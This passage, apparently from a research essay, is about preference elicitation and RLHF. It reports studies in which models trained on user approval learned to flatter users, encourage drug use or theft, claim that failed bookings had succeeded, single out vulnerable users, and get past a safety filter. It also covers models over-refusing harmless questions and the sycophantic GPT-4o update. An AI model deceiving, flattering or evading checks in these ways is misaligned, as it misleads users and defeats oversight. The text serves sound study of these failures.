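Others may object that retesting costs too much. The researchers estimate that repeating 5% of 10,000 annotations, at 50 cents each, would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They accept that human feedback could matter less as developers train models on tasks with answers that a program can check, but note that safety training, personalization and evaluation still rely on human judgments. They also concede that the extent of the problem and its effect on finished models remain open questions.

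Developers can't easily avoid the problem by recruiting different people. Annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency.

### The annotator's state

An annotator's state might affect their judgments, just as eating lunch can change what a child will work for. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that annotators who work under sustained distress may come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation. They have no direct evidence of this, but draw on reports of psychological strain among content moderators, who do related work, sometimes for the same contractors.

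Suppose that annotators make 20% of judgments under strain, and that strain raises the chance of choosing the more validating response by 15 percentage points. The overall rate of choosing that response then rises by 0.2 × 15, or 3 points. Collecting more data under the same conditions would measure this shift more precisely but wouldn't remove it. If strain instead affected only a few annotators at random, and in different directions, its effects would tend to cancel out.

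A shift from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the difference in Bradley–Terry scores. How much this changes the trained model depends on how strongly RLHF penalizes drift from the starting model. If the starting model was equally likely to write either response, the trained model would write the validating response about 1.13 times as often as the other with a penalty strength of 1, and about 3.3 times as often with a penalty strength of 0.1. The effect could become noticeable if it occurred across many conversations about grief or loneliness.

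Ordinary retests could miss the effect of strain on annotators' choices, because annotators who are equally strained on both occasions may still give very consistent answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest checking whether choices drift during a work session, or after annotators have seen a lot of distressing material. Their hypothesis would lose support if choices stayed stable after accounting for the topic, the AI model and the instructions. A developer could also repeat the same comparisons early and late in a shift, so that changes in the material aren't mistaken for changes in the annotator.

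### Whether practice makes preferences more stable

People may become more consistent as they learn what matters to them. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, tested this with annoying noises, because people were unlikely to have existing preferences about them. Each noise had a volume, a length and a payment for listening. The 84 students first read about, listened to or chose between some noises. Some choices were easy because the two noises were the same but one paid less. Others required a trade-off, such as accepting a louder noise for more money.

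All the students then made 45 difficult choices and rated the noises. Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often a choice conflicted with the later ratings. They conclude that practice with hard choices stabilized preferences the most, but the total number of conflicts didn't differ significantly between the groups they compared. Practice had a clearer effect on confidence. Students who had practiced with easy choices expressed stronger preferences than those who had practiced with hard ones, but were no more consistent. An annotator's confidence after a few easy examples may therefore be a poor predictor of how stable their later judgments will be.

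In another of their experiments, 39 students made 12 choices, each among three microwave ovens, and then rated all the ovens. Choices conflicted with the final ratings 60% of the time in the first half and 49% in the second. Random choices would have conflicted about 67% of the time, so the students were still quite inconsistent in the second half.

Practice may not explain the whole improvement, because the later choices were also closer in time to the final ratings. If preferences drift, as they did in the snack experiment, later choices will match those ratings better even if people aren't becoming more stable. A fairer test would compare pairs of repeats separated by equal amounts of time, some early in the work and some late. If practice helps, the late pairs should agree more than the early ones.

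### Using repeats to tell the explanations apart

Asking the same questions again after both short and long gaps can separate lasting change from constant error. The table shows the three explanations discussed earlier for 68% agreement after three days, assuming that people don't remember their previous answers.

| Explanation | Agreement within a session | Agreement after three days | Use of a "no preference" option |
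|---|---|---|---|
| A steady 80% tendency on every pair | 68% | 68% | Rare |
| Firm preferences on 36% of pairs and guesses on the rest | 68% | 68% | Common on the guessed pairs |
| Certainty each day, but 32% of preferences change in between | 100% | 68% | Rare |

Asking about each pair ten times would distinguish a steady tendency from a mixture of firm preferences and guesses. Someone with a steady tendency would give their usual answer about eight times out of ten on every pair, while someone with a mixture would give the same answer every time on some pairs and split about evenly on others. Asking only three times wouldn't be enough, because all three answers would match 52% of the time in both cases. Letting people say they have no preference is much less work than asking ten times, although some people will guess anyway.

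Repeating a question several times also shows the order of the answers. Someone who chooses A in three sessions and then B in the next three has probably changed their mind, while someone who keeps switching between them probably hasn't. A developer can then show the person the conflicting answers and ask about them.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items between repeats to make it harder for annotators to remember their earlier answers. They also suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with a minimum of 15 to 20 repeats each.

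That is enough to estimate the quality of a whole dataset, but not to judge most individuals. With 20 repeated comparisons, someone who guesses every time has about a 6% chance of matching their earlier answers on 14 or more. If a developer removed everyone who scored below 14, they would exclude nearly all the guessers, but also 47% of people who consistently have an 80% chance of choosing the option they prefer.

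## When elicitation or learning changes the preference

Asking the same question twice can show that someone's preference has changed, but not what changed it. A girl who chose crackers on Monday and juice on Tuesday may have eaten a lot of crackers in between, or tasted a new juice and liked it. The analyst may have smiled when she reached for the juice. If a program had been picking her snacks and learning from her reactions, it may have shifted her taste toward whatever most easily pleased her.

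The girl's four possible histories illustrate satiation, learning from experience, influence from how she was asked, and influence from a system whose training rewards it for getting the answer she gives. Manipulation means changing a person's choice or preference in ways that bypass their judgment and that they would not endorse if they understood them. The table applies this definition to each case.

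| Case | Example | Is it manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Satiation | A child turns down juice after three cups | No, unless someone supplied the three cups to get a refusal |
| Learning from experience | A child tries a puzzle and finds that she likes it | No, if the experience is a fair sample |
| Influence by the way of asking | An annotator picks the fuller answer because the instructions ask for thoroughness | Not if the annotator knows and accepts the instructions, but a hidden cue that the annotator would object to could count |
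| Influence by a system that gains from the answer | A chatbot flatters a user, who rates it highly | Yes, if the flattery gets around the user's judgment, but not if the chatbot earned the rating with a good explanation |

### Satiation

Recent access to an item can change its ranking in a preference assessment. Behaviorist Book Club summarizes a study in which four children with developmental delays took paired-choice assessments under different conditions. Every child chose items most often after going without them for 24 to 48 hours, least often after spending ten minutes with them just before the assessment, and at a rate in between when neither was arranged.

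Redden argues in *Desire over Time* that a strong desire is better understood as a current state than as a lasting trait, because satiation affects nearly every experience. The desire depends on how much of something a person has had, how varied it was, and how long ago they had it. A self-described chocoholic may want no chocolate after finishing a box.

An AI system can easily mistake satiation for a change of mind. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of a person who has just eaten breakfast and so doesn't want an assistant to serve it. They think it generally makes little sense to call this a change in what the person values, but programs that learn from feedback often don't distinguish between the two. Recording when the person last had the item, and asking again later, would usually be enough to tell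 them apart.

### Changing preferences on purpose

Some changes last longer, and behavior analysts have produced them deliberately. In *Some Determinants of Changes in Preference Over Time*, Hanley, Iwata and Roscoe (2006) repeatedly assessed the leisure preferences of ten adults with developmental disabilities over three to six months. Preferences stayed fairly stable for eight of them, although earlier research had suggested that repeated assessments give highly variable results.

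The researchers then tried to shift preferences while continuing the assessments with two participants. To weaken a preference, they gave extended daily access to high-ranked items. To strengthen one, they held brief sessions that paired low-ranked items with food and social interaction, which they expected to work as rewards. They found that they could change preferences systematically.

Hanley and colleagues suggest that similar things happen without anyone planning them. A day center might leave the radio on until a woman who loved music stops choosing it, or the most popular staff member might always be the one who brings out the jigsaw. With only two participants, the results show that preferences can change in these ways, but not how often they do. They also give assessors a reason to behave the same way with every item. A therapist who chats while handing over one toy but says nothing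 with the others could slowly raise that toy's rank.

Denying people access to an item can make them like it more, whereas too much access can have the opposite effect. In *Psychological Reactance and the Dynamics of Preference in Children*, Gadaire, McGarry and colleagues (2023) found items that three participants liked moderately and about equally. They randomly assigned each item to be freely available, kept out of sight, or regularly presented and then taken away. After 60 to 75 days, all three participants liked the items that were taken away more than they had at the start. For one participant, a progressive-ratio test showed similar shifts in how well the items worked as reinforcers.

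If each participant had been equally likely to go up or down, all three would have gone up one time in eight, so the result needs repeating with more people. But the design is good, because comparing the denied items with the hidden ones, which were also unavailable, can separate the effect of being refused something from the effect of going without it.

Most preference assessments also involve taking items away, and doing this for weeks might make some items more attractive. However, results were stable for eight of Hanley's ten participants, which suggests that repeated assessment doesn't usually disturb preferences much.

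Learning from experience changes preferences too, and assessors encourage this learning by letting a student sample each toy before the first trial. A student who has seen a toy light up knows more about it, so the later choice is probably better evidence of what the student likes.

Pairing is harder to judge because it doesn't work by giving people information. Suppose a man only watches television, and staff pair gardening with snacks and praise so that he comes to enjoy it. Under the definition above, this is manipulation only if he would also object to it once he understood it. He might well be glad to have a second hobby. But if he has little speech, the staff have to guess whether he would object, and they are the ones who decided that he should garden.

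### When the way of asking changes the answer

Annotators may answer differently when they know what their answers are for. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people who believed they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgments to teach it norms they thought it should follow. This would distort a study of the annotators' own tastes, but it could improve a study of how they think an AI should behave.

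Simply responding to an item can also make it more attractive. In *cue-approach training*, people see items one at a time, some paired with a cue, and press a button when the cue appears. *Mechanisms of Long-Term Nonexternally Reinforced Preference Change* reports that people later favored the cued items. With a neutral cue, the odds of choosing a cued item over an uncued one were 1.25 to 1, a probability of about 56%, and they were almost the same one and three months later. When the cue signaled an incentive, the initial effect was similar but had disappeared after a month.

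The shift in preference is small, but it matters for interfaces that get people to tap some options more than others. Choosing something can also make a person value it more, though perhaps only if they might actually receive it. Annotators rarely receive what they choose, so this effect may be weaker for them than for a child who gets the toy they picked.

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence against a large effect of elicitation. It had 388 participants and covered three subjects: which articles people would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Some participants spent five minutes answering questions from GPT-4, while others wrote a paragraph about their preferences. Everyone then judged the same test cases. The proportion who said yes to each case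 was about the same whether or not people had talked to the model.

This is reassuring but limited evidence. The study compared groups, not the same people before and after, so individual shifts in opposite directions would have canceled out. Each method had only 20 to 30 participants per subject. Even with the three kinds of GPT-4 interview combined, chance alone could produce a gap of about 20 points on a single question. The study had no group that went straight to the test cases, since the people who wrote a paragraph also had to think about their preferences first.

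Some participants in Li and colleagues' study departed from what they had written. One wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. This person probably hadn't thought of universities, so the example seems to have revealed an existing preference rather than changed it. Nobody was training GPT-4 on the participants' answers, so it also had no incentive to favor any particular one.

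Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change the answers people gave when comparing clips of a car in a simple game. In the game, each move loses a point, each coin adds one, and reaching the goal adds 50. RLHF requires an assumption about how people make such comparisons. Under the partial-return model, people prefer the clip that scores more points. Under the regret model, they prefer the clip with better decisions, meaning the one where the car gives up fewer points compared with the best possible play.

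Suppose the goal is ten moves away. In clip A, the car drives three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins, for a score of −1. In clip B, it drives three moves toward the goal and scores −3. Clip A has the higher score, but its car is now 13 moves from the goal. If both cars then drive straight to the goal, the car in clip A will finish with 36 points and the car in clip B with 40. People who judge by points will choose A, and people who judge by decisions will choose B. A program that assumes the wrong method for either group will misinterpret that group's choices.

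One study tested three ways to make people's choices fit a particular model. Showing people the relevant number for each clip and training them to judge in a particular way both worked well. Rewording the question helped only for some models in some settings. When participants had to apply their training to a new task, their choices did not fit one of the models, perhaps because the process was too tiring.

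Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. This is convincing for a game with fixed scoring, because the rules already determine what is good and the training only explains what the question means. A conversation about grief has no such rules, so a developer who trains annotators to prefer whichever reply leaves the user happiest has already decided part of what the annotators were supposed to reveal.

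It seems reasonable to describe the training as instruction if it clarifies the question and leaves the answer open, and as distortion if it rules out answers that people would still want to give. A developer could check by collecting some unconstrained answers before training, then showing people where their trained answers differ and asking which they stand by. People who say they had misread the question have received instruction, but if they say they were only following the rules, their trained answers may hide a real disagreement. A better fit to the model can't show whether training instructed people or distorted their answers, because training people to follow a formula will improve the fit whatever they value.

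### How training on approval can change a person

A system that learns from approval can influence people without anyone intending it to. Suppose a man thinking of quitting his job talks to a chatbot about it every evening.

1. The chatbot's replies vary by chance. Some list the risks of quitting, and others tell him that he is braver than his colleagues.
2. He gives more thumbs-ups to the flattering replies.
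3. The developer trains the model to produce more replies like those. The data show that he approved, but not why.
4. After weeks of praise, he has become surer of himself and less willing to hear about risks, so flattery earns his approval even more reliably.
5. The developer collects new feedback, finds that he prefers flattery, and trains the model on that too.

Approval rises with each round, so the developer's charts show progress. If the man's tastes had stayed the same, the model would only have exploited his existing liking for flattery. The change in his tastes makes the problem harder to detect, because the new feedback accurately reflects what he now likes.

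Training can reward the model for changing him if each reply is credited with the approval that follows over a long period. A reply that makes him easier to please can then earn credit for every later thumbs-up it brings. If each reply gets credit only for the thumbs-up that immediately follows, approval he gives weeks later doesn't count.

Carroll and colleagues show this with an invented example. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. He scores a program +10 each time it leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him a conspiracy theory. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives the program +100 for each new theory and −100 for leaving him alone. Being left alone returns him to his old views.

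Over *H* steps, leaving Bob alone earns 10*H* points. Showing him a theory every time earns −100 on the first step and 100 on each later step, or 100*H* − 200 in total.

| Steps | Leave Bob alone | Show a theory every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

A program that maximizes Bob's approval over three or more steps will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The table uses the score Bob gives at each step. Over three steps, the result changes if the program uses only his initial standards or only his final ones.

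| Whose standards count | Leave Bob alone | Show a theory every time | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each step | 30 | 100 | Show theories |
| Bob's at the start | 30 | −300 | Leave him alone |
| Bob's at the end | 30 | 300 | Show theories |

According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems trained on clicks over time resemble the first row of this table, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They liken ordinary RLHF to the last row, because annotators judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Although using Bob's starting standards seems safer, the program would work to keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started out as one.

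The example depends on adding up scores from two versions of Bob as if they used the same scale, which comparisons alone can't justify. If we subtract 200 from both of the influenced Bob's scores, he still prefers theories to being left alone by 200 points, and a Bradley–Terry model would predict the same choices. But showing theories would now score −100 at every step and would never be worthwhile. The incentive is therefore clearest when a system counts something like clicks or thumbs-ups, which it can add up whether or not they mean the same thing to a person who has changed.

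### Models trained on what users approve of

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small language model that already had safety training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. When simulated users wanted support for drug use, theft or violence, the model learned to encourage them. When a booking failed, it learned to report success, because the user couldn't see the error. With users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made them much more likely to go ahead.

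Only the last of these comes close to changing what a person wants. The false booking changes what the user believes happened, but the user still wants the ticket. But because both get a thumbs-up, they look the same in the training data.

The model could also learn to single out users who rewarded harmful behavior. In one experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model identified them from details of their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, because those tests didn't include the cues that triggered the behavior.

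Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems, and wrote the instructions that made some users reward bad advice. Their experiments therefore show what training does with such feedback, but not how common it is. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two, so the results don't confirm Carroll's prediction about longer periods. Williams and colleagues also expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it and can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

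A real case followed in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. The problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday the company began to restore the previous version.

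The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. User feedback can favor agreeable replies, so the company thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift. But the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI did not report a test that isolated the ratings' effect.

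Before release, automated tests of behavior generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured it. The company released the update despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

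*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta deliberately trained a model on user approval, using the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from the company's chatbot. Meta trained a reward model to predict hearts, then gave it different weights alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with randomly assigned users, a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a larger one by 28%.

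The model's tone became more positive and bubbly. When hearts had too much weight, it began ending replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly, so the model seems to have learned to create the situations in which people use hearts. The heart predictor also tended to give justified refusals lower scores. According to the paper's introduction, the trained models maintained helpfulness and safety, but in its results both scores fell, and helpfulness fell further when hearts had more weight.

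People give hearts to only about one reply in a thousand, so a 28% increase brings the rate to roughly 1.3 per thousand. The training used the reactions of a small minority to change the chatbot's tone for everyone. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week. But people who already liked the chatbot might do both, so this correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people better off.

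*Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives some evidence that real users reward the kind of reply that Williams and colleagues worried about. It examined chatbot conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-ups than conversations overall, and this held for every type of distortion studied. The distortion may not have caused the higher ratings, because people who bring personal problems to a chatbot might rate it more generously whatever it says, but a developer who trained on those ratings would still be rewarding distortion.

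Together, these studies show fairly clearly that approval can reward flattery and that training on approval can produce more of it. The evidence that real users' preferences then change is much weaker. The live tests at OpenAI and Meta counted reactions, and neither company reported asking users before and after what they wanted from a chatbot.

### Why people disagree about the line

Bob's scores don't show whether the program manipulated him. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and has an AI trainer that can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she scores being left alone at +10 and a nudge at −100. Once a nudge has energized her, she scores nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100. Her scores are identical to Bob's, but many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy theories.

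The difference must therefore come from something the scores leave out. Diana may have signed up for the nudges, and she can see what they are for. Bob's program may influence him by showing him false claims. Even Diana's case is open to dispute, because someone who is tired and has asked not to be disturbed may be entitled to stay on the couch.

The requirement that people would endorse the influence is also hard to apply, because it doesn't specify which version of the person has to endorse it. After the change, Bob is pleased to have learned what he sees as the truth. If that approval were enough, any influence thorough enough to win people over would be legitimate, but if only his earlier views counted, nobody could legitimately change his mind. Requiring that he understand what happened helps somewhat, since he might be less pleased if he learned that the program showed him theories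 because they got more clicks.

Influence can also be harmful without being manipulative. Another character, Derek, dreams of being a poet and will hate it if he becomes one. An assistant that openly encourages him is doing what he wants and isn't bypassing his judgment, but he still ends up miserable.

Some people would add that manipulation requires intent, which is difficult to establish for an AI model. When Williams and colleagues had their trained model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user. They warn that such reasoning may not reflect what produces the replies. The definition used here avoids the question of intent because it depends on the method and whether the person would endorse it. It can therefore also cover effects that nobody planned, such as those of a misleading button that a designer misplaced by accident.

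### Safeguards

The simplest protection is an assessor with no stake in the answer. A company could have people or a separate program ask users what they want, and keep the results out of the chatbot's training. If an assessor's verdict affects training, the model can learn to get past it. Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk users out of their trips instead, which the filter was less likely to catch. Mixing in ordinary safety training didn't help much either, even when it made up 75% of the data.

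Independent assessors also need the power to stop a release. GPT-4o's expert testers noticed something was wrong, but OpenAI gave more weight to users' reactions. OpenAI has since said it will block releases over problems in areas such as deception and personality, even when user tests look good and the evidence of a problem is only qualitative.

A baseline records what people wanted before a system could influence them, and is most useful for comparison with what they want later. A system that treats the baseline as a permanent target can hold people to views they have outgrown, or push Derek into a life he will hate. Retraining on new answers doesn't solve this, because people the system has already changed may ask it to carry on.

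A before-and-after difference could still come from a news story or from growing older. To separate the system's effect from these, a developer needs a comparison group that the system hasn't influenced. Meta's test assigned users to different models at random, so the company could have asked each group the same questions about what they wanted. An 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 53% at the usual significance level requires about 4,400 people in each group, which is easy for a large company.

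Targeted influence is much harder to detect. If a model shifts the answers of 2% of users by 30 percentage points and doesn't affect anyone else, the average moves by only 0.6 points, and the same test would need about 109,000 people per group. A developer would do better to look separately at people who seem dependent on the chatbot. The comparison also becomes less reliable as use spreads, because people who don't use the system still talk to people who do.

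Asking people to reconsider later lets them judge an influence after its immediate effect has worn off. Someone who liked a flattering reply might see it differently a month later, especially after learning that the model had been trained on thumbs-ups. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction follows similar reasoning. It should discourage tricks that people come to regret, such as clickbait that makes them stop trusting a site. But as Bob's example shows, counting approval over a longer period can also reward a model for changing people slowly. The later judgment should therefore come from an independent assessor and not feed back into the reward.

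Carroll and colleagues propose a strict way to combine these judgments. A system may influence someone only if every version of that person it could produce would rate the result at least as highly as having no system. This would protect Bob, but it would also stop Diana's trainer, because the tired Diana objects. For many systems, the rule would allow only inaction. A developer could relax the rule by letting a system proceed when a person's earlier and later judgments agree, and asking someone independent to review the case when they don't.

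## Whether elicited preferences match what people want

A survey can show that a chatbot has changed what people say they want, but neither surveys nor the comparisons developers use in training can show whether what people say is a good guide to what they want. Behavior analysts can check their preference rankings with a reinforcer assessment, which tests whether a person will work for an item. This is informative because working for a toy is a different response from picking it out of a pair. A similar test for AI would need an outcome that matters to the person and doesn't come from another round of the same ratings or comparisons.

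### Why predicting more comparisons isn't enough

A reward model that predicts comparisons held out of its training has learned how annotators choose, including their mistakes. Suppose annotators pick the correct answer in 80 of 100 test comparisons and a confident wrong answer in the other 20. A reward model that also favors confident wrong answers could predict all 100 choices. One that always favors the correct answer would predict only 80, so a developer who selected the model with the higher predictive accuracy would keep the one that rewards wrong answers.

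*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a real fault of this kind. The researchers trained language models to be both helpful and harmless, with a reward model for each goal. When they gave harmlessness a high weight, the language models refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, and the harmlessness reward model gave these refusals high scores. A second reward model that wasn't used in training gave them low scores. The problem didn't arise on another dataset, where the requests were harmful and refusing was correct, so a test using only such requests would have missed it.

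Accuracy can also be a poor guide to which reward model will train the best language model. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) compared two sizes of the same reward model that predicted preferences about equally well, and the larger one gave notably better results in training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), reward models that were more accurate on RewardBench2, a standard set of test comparisons, tended to produce less improvement in training. Accuracy on prompts like those used in training was a better guide. But the researchers measured improvement with another reward model, so we don't know which of the trained models people would have preferred.

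### Judgments by the people concerned

One remedy is to ask the person who will receive the answer which version they prefer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this with 87 people, who supplied questions from their own ChatGPT histories and personal details such as their jobs, tastes and recent activities. For each question, an AI model wrote one answer using relevant details and one without them. The person then chose the answer they would rather receive.

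Under ordinary instructions, people preferred the personalized answer 39% of the time and the other answer 42% of the time, and rated the two about the same in the remaining cases. When the instructions encouraged the AI model to use personal details whenever possible, the figures were 35% and 49%. The researchers had selected pairs in which the details made a large difference, so these figures don't show how often personalization helps in everyday use.

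The researchers then tested whether automated judges could predict people's choices, using 291 pairs in which the person had called one answer much better. GPT-5.2 was right 58.1% of the time, or 59.6% when given a list of criteria. A pretrained reward model, Skywork, was right 58.8% of the time without the personal details and 52.9% with them. Always choosing the unpersonalized answer would have been right 55% of the time. With only 291 pairs, chance could explain the best judge's advantage over that baseline.

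The judges also erred consistently toward personalized answers. When they could see the personal details, GPT-5.2 chose the personalized answer 67% of the time and Skywork 81%, compared with 45% for the users. A judge can easily detect that an answer mentions the user's job, but the user is better placed to know whether the job is relevant to the question.

A much simpler rule would have done better. Users tended to prefer personalized answers from GPT and Claude, but unpersonalized ones from Gemini. A rule based on that pattern would have predicted about 64% of their choices, although nobody could have known the pattern in advance. The researchers' own reward model, trained on other users' choices, reached 72.8%. It beat the simple rule on each AI model's answers, so it had learned more than which AI models' personalization people liked. Its accuracy was also close to the 74% rate at which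 people repeated their own strong preferences three days later.

These results are a good reason to test an LLM judge against the people it stands in for. But they don't fully solve the problem, because the users were comparing answers they had just read. Someone who asks how to treat a rash, for example, won't know which answer was better until they have tried the treatment.

### Later satisfaction and regret

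In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when feedback comes after the outcome. They trained two versions of a shopping chatbot, with a language model playing the customer. The simulated customer gave feedback on one version right after the conversation, and on the other after learning something about how its purchase had turned out.

The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of the two chatbots. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then found out whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product.

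| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on later feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |
| Success score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The success score was −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one, with the full point for the cheapest suitable product. A developer who saw only the first row would think the chatbots were equally good. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. A customer would be pleased with that answer at first, but disappointed when the television arrived.

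Liang and colleagues train without real outcomes by having a language model simulate what happens after the purchase. The simulation doesn't use what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. Simulating outcomes is practical for televisions, which have specifications, but it would be much harder for advice about leaving a marriage, because nobody can reliably simulate the next ten years.

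Regret also depends on people finding out that something went wrong. *Who's in Charge?* looked at rated conversations in which users seemed to have acted on a chatbot's advice or adopted its false claims. Users gave a thumbs-up much less often than usual when they had, for example, sent a personal message written by the chatbot that no longer felt like their own. This is partly because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's regret. But users who had adopted false beliefs gave a thumbs-up more often than usual. People who still believe a conspiracy theory have no reason to regret the conversation that convinced them, so a developer who relies on later satisfaction also needs an independent check on the facts.

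### Success and choices with real costs

Success at a task depends less on how people feel about the help they got. Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's first ratings and their success scores for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback. Many everyday tasks also have an outcome that someone can check, such as whether a program runs or a permit application is approved.

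However, the task has to be the person's own. The shoppers in the study were following requirements that the researchers had set, whereas a real buyer might get the 8K television and realize that an ordinary one would have been fine. A student who asks for help with an essay may want to hand it in by Friday or to learn to write. A chatbot that writes the whole essay helps the student meet the deadline but doesn't help them learn to write.

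Choices in which people actually give up money or time are the closest match to a reinforcer assessment. A user could try two assistants for a month each and then choose which to keep, knowing that the one they prefer will cost a little more or take longer to answer. Unlike most annotators, they would get what they chose, and the added expense or wait would give them a reason to choose carefully.

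People differ in what they can spare, though. A parent with five free minutes may refuse a wait that a retired person accepts, even if the parent cares more about the answer. It therefore seems safer to compare choices made by the same person. There is less evidence for this criterion in AI than for later ratings, and the behavioral results suggest caution, since progressive-ratio tests matched preference rankings only loosely.

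### How strong a preference is

Requiring people to give something up for an option can also show how strongly they prefer it, which a choice between two answers can't. AI developers have easier ways to estimate this, the most direct being a graded label such as "slightly better" or "much better". People repeat their "much better" choices somewhat more often than their "slightly better" ones, so the labels probably carry some information about strength. But annotators with equally strong preferences may choose different labels, and they lose nothing by exaggerating.

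Response time is another possible clue, because people often choose faster when their preference is stronger. But it is noisy, because it also depends on how quickly the annotator reads and how long the question is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by comparing times only within groups of similar choices, such as those made by one annotator.

Suppose an annotator takes 12 seconds to choose A over B and 40 seconds to choose C over D. ResponseRank ranks the faster choice first, the slower one second, and a dummy item with a score of 0 last. It then trains the reward model to reproduce this order, using a Plackett–Luce model in which each choice's score is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's. The order has a probability of about 49% if the gap is 2 for A over B and 1 for C over D, but about 22% if the gaps are swapped, so training favors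 a larger gap for the faster choice. Ranking the dummy item last pushes both gaps above 0, since a chosen answer should score higher than the one it beat. With only one choice in a group, the method reduces to Bradley–Terry.

In tests on artificial data, ResponseRank needed 61–83% as much data as Bradley–Terry to reach the same performance. The researchers confirmed, by shuffling the response times, that this advantage depended on the times being informative about preference strength. But the times were simulated, with a built-in link between speed and strength. On language data, the researchers used annotator agreement as the sign of strength instead, so they haven't shown that real reading times would help.

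Even accurate response times might measure the wrong kind of preference strength. An annotator asked for the capital of Australia might choose Canberra over Sydney in two seconds and rate it much better, without caring about either answer. The same person might spend an hour choosing between two treatments for their child and care enormously. Speed mainly shows how easy a choice is, while effort shows what a person will give up for an option. Justin, for example, pressed a switch up to 30 times for a piece of his favorite snacks.

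This matters for making decisions under risk, the first use that Kaufmann and colleagues mention. An AI system choosing between a safe, mediocre option and a better one that occasionally ends in disaster needs estimates of how much better the good outcome is and how bad the disaster would be. Quick choices would show that people prefer the good outcome and dread the disaster, but not how to weigh one against the other.

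### The same check on language models

Researchers have also run preference tests on language models, using "preference" to mean a tendency to choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. Larger models' choices fit a single scale of scores more closely, but no model received what it chose. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran something closer to a reinforcer assessment on seven models. Scores fitted to the models' choices predicted 94% of further choices. The researchers then told each model that a sponsor would fund either a high-ranked or a low-ranked outcome if its essay, translation or other work won a competition. The scores did not predict the quality of this work, as blind LLM judges preferred the work done for the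 high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. When the researchers instead urged the models to do well, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models had room to improve.

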